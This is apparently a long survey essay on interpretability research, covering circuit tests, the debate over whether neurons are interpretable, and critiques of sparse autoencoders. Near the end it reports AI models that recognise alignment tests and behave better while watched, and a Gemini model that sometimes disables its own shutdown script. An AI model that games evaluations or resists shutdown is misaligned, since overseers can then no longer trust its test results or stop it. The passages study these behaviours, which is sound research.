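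Failing the equivalence test isn't very damaging, since a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference will probably score below the full model on most prompts. Failing the independence test is worse, because it means information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, a more lenient test, and concluded that they are far from being random parts of the model. All these tests depend on how the researcher ablates, and more than one circuit could pass them.

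He and his colleagues narrowed the claim to one they could test exactly, which was that some set of at most $k$ heads carries the answer in the names task. They patched a set of heads at the last token and counted how often GPT-2 switched to the other prompt's answer. For 14 influential heads, they measured all 16,384 possible sets on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

GPT-2 small needed three heads to get above 90%. Five models with the same design but different random seeds needed only two, and in each of them exactly one pair was enough. This is a counterexample to the idea that circuits are never unique, though it holds for one threshold and one kind of patch. These heads also don't replace Wang and colleagues' larger circuit, which explains how the model arrives at the answer as well as which heads deliver it.

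The usual practice is to test many candidates on one batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they still passed 16% of the time. The best of many noisy estimates is usually too high, much as the best of many voxels looked active in the dead salmon. He and colleagues instead keep sampling until the evidence crosses a threshold that accounts for the search across candidates. In 3,600 trials of this method, no false claim of this size passed. They then used it to confirm 220 of 223 claims on seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Showing that a set of heads is enough took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, while showing that no pair of heads would do took 100,000 to 300,000, which may be why few researchers try to show it.

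These tests treat the kind of prompt as fixed, but circuits can also depend on wording. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which EAP-IG, an automatic circuit finder, produced markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

### What interventions rule out

Patching a whole component with its value from another ordinary prompt rules out the most common artifact of probes, which is finding information that the network doesn't use. If the answer changes as predicted, the component passes on something that matters for those prompts. This kind of patch is also less likely than a probe to give a misleading positive result on a random network. A probe can score well on a network that can't do the task, but such a network has no right answer for a patch to transfer. This protection weakens once researchers train the patch, so learned directions and maps need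 the comparisons with whole activations, random networks and new names.

A successful patch doesn't show that the researcher has named the component correctly. If a latent labeled "legal language" actually responds to long formal sentences, increasing its activation may still make a model's text sound more like a contract. To tell which description is right, the researcher needs prompts that have one property without the other, such as a contract written in short, casual sentences.

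## Did weak tools turn the field away from neurons?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong units for studying a language model. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of that evidence. If he is right, one badly designed network and some weak tools led the field to spend years training SAEs it may not have needed.

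### How neurons came to look unreadable

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers used as a common test case. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the same network where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they and their colleagues published in *Zoom In* (2020). They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. InceptionV1's last layer looked even worse, with almost no easily interpretable neurons.

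In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to develop a theory for these observations. They wrote that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models, but also that it was very unclear how far their toy results applied to real networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable even by the researchers' most generous measure.

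Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported a different problem in 2021. The sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, or a linear combination of neurons, could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and another concept in the next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists these shifting explanations among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. But anyone who used a single dataset would have seen only one concept, so the BERT neurons had looked more interpretable than they were. Weak tools can therefore make neurons look either more or less interpretable than they are, which matters for the newer results too.

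### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape in both pictures, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That may well be right, but people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A stricter test would show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without the V. If the neuron responds only to the V shapes, the shape explains why it responded to the original pictures.

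His argument about the circuit in *Zoom In* is stronger. For the car feature to be stored across the dog neurons, some later neuron has to read that combination, and he found that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. One of the best-known examples of superposition in a real network may therefore have been ordinary composition, in which a dog neuron uses car-like features to some extent.

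Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As a network trains, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. In one of his examples, a neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally also to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair.

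To test whether InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons were inevitable, he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in the improved version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

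The small versions are the most useful evidence, because the two explanations make different predictions about them. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run short of neurons, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata instead found that the smaller networks' neurons were coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network has several. Clean neurons in a very large model wouldn't distinguish between the explanations nearly as well, because Elhage and colleagues would also expect neurons to get cleaner when a model has enough of them. Their paper used a definition of features as what neurons in a sufficiently large model represent.

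But the improved InceptionV1 is a different network from the one researchers studied in 2020. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, although the least legible neurons he could find had spread into related concepts. The messiness researchers saw in 2020 was therefore real, and their mistake was to generalize from an unusual network. Cammarata likewise blames the architecture first and says weak tools amplified its problems. His percentages also depend on a judgment about what counts as easy to interpret.

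A shared tool did distort InceptionV1, but too late to explain the original findings. Lucent, a library for visualizing what image networks respond to, includes a version of the model translated from TensorFlow to PyTorch. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the translation introduced small differences in a normalization layer, which significantly changed the model's behavior. The paper identified the problem only by comparing Lucent's version with the original TensorFlow version, which the *Zoom In* team had used. Anyone who checked the original findings with the uncorrected library would have used a slightly different network.

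### Three choices in measuring a neuron

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% aren't yet understood.

Splitting neurons by sign makes sense for modern models because of how their MLPs work. In a gated MLP, each neuron compares the residual stream with two learned vectors instead of one. If $g$ is the match with the "gate" vector and $u$ the match with the "up" vector, the activation is

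$$a=\sigma(g)\,u$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero when $g$ is negative and comes close to $g$ itself when $g$ is large. With the gate wide open, therefore,

$$a\approx g\,u=\tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\big]$$

A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when the residual stream points along the sum of the up and gate vectors, and strongly negative when it points along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the sum and the difference are almost at right angles. The neuron therefore detects two nearly unrelated directions and adds opposite vectors to the stream in response. A researcher who lists the strong positive and negative activations together will see two unrelated topics and call the neuron polysemantic.

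Merging positive and negative activations can make neurons in newer models look messier than they are, but it can't explain the low scores behind the 2023 verdicts. The neurons Bricken and colleagues studied used ReLU, which never outputs a negative number, and GPT-2's activation function hardly goes below zero.

The second choice is how far down a neuron's activation range to look. Qwen3-32B has a neuron that activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether this neuron has one function or several depends on the researcher's cutoff. Cammarata estimates that, on strong activations alone, the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, though from fairly small samples.

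Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the effect of this choice. They compared sign-split neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. A judge had to pick out the texts that activated each unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Two researchers could therefore run the same test on the same neurons and disagree about whether neurons are worse than learned features, just because they sampled different activations.

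The third choice is which context a tool uses to decide whether two activations belong together. Tools usually use the text before each token. Cammarata found that the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. A language model predicts the next token, so some neurons will make sense only to someone who can see what comes next.

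### Do the weak activations matter?

If a network barely uses a neuron's weak activations, it seems reasonable to ignore them when describing the neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, relies on weak activations. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 to begin with, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. They also found that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

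Removing weak activations can barely change a model's average loss but greatly increase its loss on rare prompts. Suppose some weak activations matter on only one prompt in a thousand, where removing them doubles the loss. If all prompts are about equally hard, the average loss rises by only 0.1%. A researcher can ignore those activations when studying how the model behaves on ordinary text, but not when looking for a rare dangerous behavior.

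The team then asked what neurons do when they fire strongly. For each context, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped contexts with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe.

Tigges and colleagues had deliberately changed the question. Two texts can look unrelated and still belong to one mode if the neuron does the same job in both. They rightly point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. So their finding doesn't directly contradict a low score from 2023, which reflected whether a person could make sense of the texts. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

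Next, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the team used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, and put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone. In a third test, a model used the description to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

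The 95% is the weakest of these results because random text is an easy comparison. One of the paper's examples is a neuron that fires for Colorado and occasionally for tornadoes. A judge who knew only about Colorado could still do very well on the first test. The simulation is harder to pass because the description has to predict both when the neuron fires and how strongly, and an error affects the model's output.

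All of these methods could still create some of the order they find. Clustering always returns clusters, and a capable agent can usually write a plausible description of them. The most important comparison is therefore with random directions, each of which mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions. Tigges and colleagues included a set of these as baselines. Their case for neurons depends on real neurons having clearly simpler roles than those mixtures, because if both looked equally simple, the simplicity would come from the method.

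### Looking at what neurons write

Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap instead studied the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for the tool John the Ripper and for the evangelist, a connection that isn't obvious from the questions alone. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" only through its negative activations, which would also make the pattern easy to miss.

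A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for things related to that fact.

A neuron can contribute to several features without contributing to them "at once". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still called the neuron basis polysemantic in August, on the grounds that each neuron contributes to several features depending on context. The "John" neuron is polysemantic in this sense, but it contributes to its two unrelated facts one at a time and adds the same name each time. A researcher studying what the neuron does to the output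 can call it clean, while one using it to detect questions about the Bible will get false alarms from questions about passwords.

Shone and Dunlap turned the vectors into words with the J-lens, which estimates the effect of a vector in a middle layer by averaging over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy groups and also filters out spurious words. Such noise would probably make neurons look messier than they are. But the lens describes everything in words, so it might produce a few plausible words even for a vector that does something hard to name, such as marking a position in a sentence. Shone and Dunlap also switched the neuron off, which guards against this to some extent.

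*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports a more practical test of whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons picked without labeled examples were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering a model's behavior with these neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. These results can be judged without agreeing on what counts as a single concept, so the researchers are less open to the charge that they chose a convenient definition.

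### Evidence from circuits and learned dictionaries

The return to neurons began before Cammarata's essay. In November 2025, the research group Transluce published work that found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). For example, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. These findings undercut a practical argument for SAEs, that neuron circuits would be too large to read.

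Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often rediscover neurons. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of many of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features made up about half or more of all feature activations. These features also tended to reappear when the team retrained a transcoder from another random seed. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of the 8,100 neuron features had a strong match in another run, compared with about 9% of the other features. Neuron features made up 7,600 of the 9,800 features with a match.

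This is good evidence that neurons have a special status, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the texts. But it doesn't show that they mean anything. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a transcoder can reduce its error by copying the neurons that contribute most, whatever they respond to. Training transcoders on an MLP with random weights would help test this explanation. If neuron features were just as common there, they would reflect how an MLP adds up its output rather than what the network learned.

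The same study contains some of the best evidence that individual neurons miss some of what a model represents. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the team looked for a unit that detects it. For about 76% of the phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons the figure was close to zero, although they scored almost perfectly on the usual statistical test for telling the phrases apart. Neurons did better in a large mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at about 20%. Someone who reads neurons one at a time would miss a phrase that the model represents only through a combination of neurons.

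A separate question is how much of a model's behavior small groups of neurons can explain. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together across many prompts. One group of six makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they instead kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so neurons in the same layers, the median was only 0.053.

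Groups of this kind explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The search may have missed many groups, and some computations may involve too many neurons to count as a small group. Either way, the result suggests that finding readable neurons falls far short of making the whole model readable. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center similarly complained that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, which in his view understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

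### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' figures for how few activations matter came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token goes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the test counted how many neurons had to be kept per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

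In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose by a factor of about

$$36\times\frac{21.5}{37.9}\approx20$$

from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. The rise was about sixfold in Qwen3 and smaller in the other two families. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons with one job each. It does make it harder to say that a model is clean in any sense that would help a person follow one prediction from start to finish.

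The share also depends on which neurons one counts. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, every token also goes through a shared expert, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. That is still a small minority, so the basic finding holds, though it is less striking.

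A more serious objection is that the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which experts handle each token, can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only computer code to one expert, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on code and look like a code neuron, even if it would also respond to many other kinds of text. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting.

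The router is part of the model, so an expert's neurons may only need to be clean on the tokens they receive. But then the router partly explains the cleanness, and we shouldn't expect a dense model's neurons to be as clean. It is also unclear whether the objection applies to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, because its routing depends much less on what the token is and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on it. Cammarata's estimate of 90% comes from Qwen3-32B, which is dense, so routing can't explain it.

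### Superposition without messy neurons

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Only superposition requires more features than dimensions. For example, two neurons might represent two features with the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space. Finding polysemantic neurons was therefore never enough to establish superposition, and a model with some monosemantic neurons may still have superposition elsewhere.

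Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects roughly this division in well-trained models that are close to full capacity, with something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, all writing to a stream of 768 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their output directions would have to overlap.

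Linsefors also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. This evidence is indirect because the count could depend on the method, much as the number of latents depends on the SAE.

If Linsefors is right, researchers were wrong to abandon neurons but not to build tools for the residual stream. Many popular SAEs are trained on the stream, where researchers never had much reason to expect individual numbers to mean anything. Turner and colleagues note that because everything passes through the stream, two components can seem strongly connected in the weights even though they never work together on real text. Even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out which of these connections the model uses.

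### Could the new tools produce cleanness?

Weak tools seem to explain part of why researchers gave up on neurons. Researchers looked mainly at what activates a neuron, paid little attention to what it writes, and had no agents to examine thousands of neurons one by one. But InceptionV1's deep layers really were messy, and the one-layer model that scored 0 had only 512 neurons. Once SAEs became routine, researchers also had less reason to check whether the early conclusion held for newer models.

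The newer tools could err in the other direction. They favor strong activations, and they can count a neuron as having one job even if it responds to several related things. Language models are also very good at finding connections. If a neuron responds to lighthouses and tax returns, an agent might describe it as detecting "guidance for people who face a hazard".

One way to measure this is to give the agent fake neurons. Take the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, mix them, and present them as one. Let $f$ be the share of these mixtures that the agent judges to have one main job, $s$ the share of genuine single-job neurons that it judges correctly, and $r$ the share it reports for the real model. The true share $t$ then follows from

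$$r=s\,t+f\,(1-t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

If $r$ is 90% and $s$ is 100%, the true share is 80% when the agent accepts half of the fake neurons ($f$ = 50%), but only 50% when it accepts 80% of them. Nobody can interpret an estimate of 90% without knowing $f$. Real polysemantic neurons may not be random pairs, so the correction would only be rough, but the test is easy to run.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These are reasonable choices because BERT's neurons seemed to have simple meanings until Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the dataset. A description that works on encyclopedia articles but fails on jailbreaks would be of little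 use for safety.

To separate the effect of the tools from that of the models, researchers would need to test old methods on new models and new methods on old ones, such as 2023 methods on Qwen3-32B and 2026 methods on GPT-2 XL and the one-layer model. If the new methods find order in the old networks, the old tools were probably the problem. If the old networks still look messy with the new methods, while Qwen3-32B looks clean even with the old ones, the networks have changed. Cammarata has done part of this for image models, where the original architecture still gave messy layers. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for language models.

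The judges shouldn't know which units are real neurons, and the set should include random directions, neurons from untrained copies of the model, and SAE latents. They should see text from before and after each token, from the whole range of activations, and from each pole separately. Cammarata's account predicts that real neurons will do clearly better than random directions on all kinds of text. If random directions do as well, the new tools are creating the order they seem to reveal. If neurons do better only on their strongest activations, the disagreement is about how much the model relies on the weak ones, which researchers can measure by removing the weak activations on the prompts they care about. The group behind inneratom-ai is planning a labeling study to test the 90% estimate.

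## Has the range of questions narrowed?

To find out whether shared tools have narrowed interpretability, someone would have to record the model, method and task of every paper over several years, then compare the trends with the tools' release dates. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The evidence consists of partial counts made for other purposes and researchers' accounts of how they chose their projects.

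Counting papers is hard partly because search terms pick out the wrong ones and miss relevant ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for "mechanistic interpretability" and mostly got work on mechanistic explanations in medicine. Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, returned only 24 papers for the term. A narrower search missed papers that don't mention their mechanistic background. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) labels each paper by method and by the part of the network studied. But it found those papers by searching for terms such as "Sparse Autoencoder", "Neuron" and "Circuit", so the total for each label would partly reflect the choice of search terms.

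### Which models researchers study

*NNsight and NDIF* has the most useful count of models. The team started with the 411 works cited in the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues, then dropped surveys, anything from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184. For each paper they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40%, although much better open models existed. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 the ratio was 10.3.

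Interpretability researchers lagged behind, but these figures don't show why. The ratio would grow even if researchers moved to larger models every year, as long as developers' models grew faster. Large models also need expensive hardware, whatever library a researcher uses. The team suspects engineering barriers and may be right, but it was also presenting a service that removes them.

Researchers can concentrate on one model even without a special library for it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT together account for 62%. The review attributes BERT's lead to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. Interest in the topic grew rapidly soon after BERT appeared in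 2018. TransformerLens was released years later, and Nanda wrote it for GPT-2-style models.

The same review has some of the best evidence that tools affect which topics researchers study. Most of the articles it covered studied formal syntax, such as parts of speech and agreement, which existing language-processing tools handle fairly easily, especially in English. Far fewer looked at negation, ellipsis or other topics that involve both syntax and meaning. Fujimura's account of "doable" problems would predict this pattern, although parts of speech are also a sensible place to start.

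A broader count suggests that concentration on a few models isn't unique to interpretability. *Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about existing models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families came up most, and most findings concerned one model and one dataset. But *Modelpedia* first ranked the papers by keywords and gave them points for naming particular models, including Llama 3, which probably exaggerates the lead of the best-known models.

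None of these counts separates out GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma 2, the models that interpretability researchers are said to overuse. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic work had been on convolutional image models, BERT-style models or GPT-style models. That is an expert impression rather than a count, and "GPT-style" covers many different models.

Available tools seem to influence which models researchers study. The opening example in TransformerLens's documentation still loads GPT-2 small. An unofficial *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 small for SAE research because people have already trained SAEs for it. After DeepMind released dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, three other teams added their own to Neuronpedia, which suggests that a model with dictionaries attracts more of them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*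 (2025) points out that training good SAEs and using a commercial model to describe the latents costs enough to be a barrier for academic groups. A group that can't afford this has to pick a model that already has SAEs and latent descriptions.

But researchers also have good scientific reasons to return to an old model. When Goodfire tested a new kind of dictionary, it chose GPT-2 small and the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to name a year later than one in the prompt. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the circuit for this task was already well known, so the team could check whether the new method found it. This kind of test calibrates the method, but it would narrow the range of questions if nobody went on to use the method on something unknown.

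TransformerLens 3.0 offers a natural experiment because it now opens thousands of models from more than 50 architecture families. If limited library support kept researchers on GPT-2, they should now study a wider range of models. Early evidence is mixed. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues studied a recent Qwen model and inneratom-ai measured 23 open models, but Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Training that many SAEs on a very large model would take a lot of compute, which may explain their choice better than habit does. nnsight could already open any PyTorch model in 2024, so library support was probably never the main limit.

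### Short prompts with one right answer

Researchers have studied narrower tasks than the models can perform. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) collects well-known results for others to replicate, and most of them concern small, self-contained predictions: the indirect object of a sentence, a year later than one already mentioned, the name of an argument in Python documentation, or the person a pronoun refers to. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* criticizes many mechanistic studies for looking at a single next token, although people use models to write long answers. Sharkey and colleagues had already made this criticism, and added that many capabilities take a model several steps.

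Activation patching suits tasks with short prompts very well, because the tokens of the two prompts line up and the researcher can measure the effect as a single logit difference. If the model instead writes 300 words of reasoning before it answers, and the patch changes the fifth word, the text of the two runs differs from there on and their words no longer line up. The researcher can still compare the final answers over many runs, but this takes far more computation and shows much less about where the patch had its effect.

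The preference for short prompts is older than patching. Psycholinguists often compare two sentences that differ in one word, and by 2016 language-model researchers were doing the same. They might check, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to "themselves" than to "herself" after "Many girls insulted". Patching libraries made these experiments easier to extend to a model's internals, so they probably reinforced the existing habit. Some researchers have started to move away from it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites a 2025 method by Haklay and colleagues that finds circuits for inputs of varying length.

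### The rush to sparse autoencoders

When people in the field say it has narrowed, they are most often talking about its methods. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls great excitement about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024, and then people saying that SAEs don't work. agarriga considers the second reaction an overcorrection.

A small field can change direction quickly. *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, Carter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on Anthropic's team. Google DeepMind's interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. When two major teams choose the same method, a large part of the field has chosen it.

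The rush of SAE papers was well under way when DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of trained SAEs, in July 2024, so the release can't have started it. It may have prolonged the rush, since a student could then write an SAE paper without training an SAE.

### SAEs on other people's problems

For a long time, researchers compared SAEs with other SAEs, mostly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. In 2025, several teams tested SAEs on problems that can be stated without mentioning SAEs.

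In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. The probes also needed little compute. There had been a good reason to expect SAEs to do well. If all the harmful training examples came from one forum and were full of slang, an ordinary classifier might learn to detect slang, whereas one that could use only a few SAE latents might rely on the latent for harmful requests and still work on prompts from other sources. Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

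Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based probes more widely, in conditions that make probing difficult. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but this is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would each win on about half the datasets through noise alone. The team therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a combination of baseline methods improved results, and found no consistent improvement. SAEs had also seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods turned out to do about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team called these results "substantially more negative" than the ones it had posted a few months earlier.

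These two studies are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is useful here because it tests steering, or pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that prompting and fine-tuning often did better on it than interpretability methods. The result for prompting is awkward for interpretability research because prompting requires no access to the model's internals.

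All three tests put SAEs at a disadvantage because the researcher already knows which concept to look for and can collect examples of it or simply ask for it. An SAE needs no labels, so its best use may be finding things that nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's team agrees, and credits SAEs with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team also mentions a counterexample to its own results, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English. The negative results are therefore good evidence against using SAEs as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to explore.

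### DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team now wanted to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to measure its progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for problems nobody can study directly yet.

The team gave several reasons. Models had become more interesting, with behaviors that were rare in earlier models, such as scheming and recognizing when they were being tested. Existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long reasoning and tool use. Progress on reverse engineering had been disappointing, and SAEs in particular left errors that did not seem to be going away.

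The DeepMind team's account of its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is the most direct testimony that a tool narrowed a research program. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by reconstruction and sparsity, adopting the measures that came with the tool. It now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant. A shortage of engineers or computing power can't explain this, since DeepMind has plenty of both.

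One of the post's examples shows what the team would rather do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Researchers there computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. The team acknowledges that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehavior, which would confound the result, but doubts that it does.

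In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its math problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt clearly said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with methods like this that take little effort, and limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.

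### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Some readers thought this would narrow the field again. One commenter argued that demanding a practical payoff steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it. The team admitted that it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded. The case for moving people depends on the answer, which the missing count would help to supply.

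*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post, seems to make the stronger criticism. Interpretability methods take extra work, and if they must always beat simpler methods on a metric, only the work that does so will survive. If one project discovers how a model plans ahead and another produces a monitor that is 1% more accurate than a prompt, only the monitor meets that standard, although the discovery may matter more in the long run.

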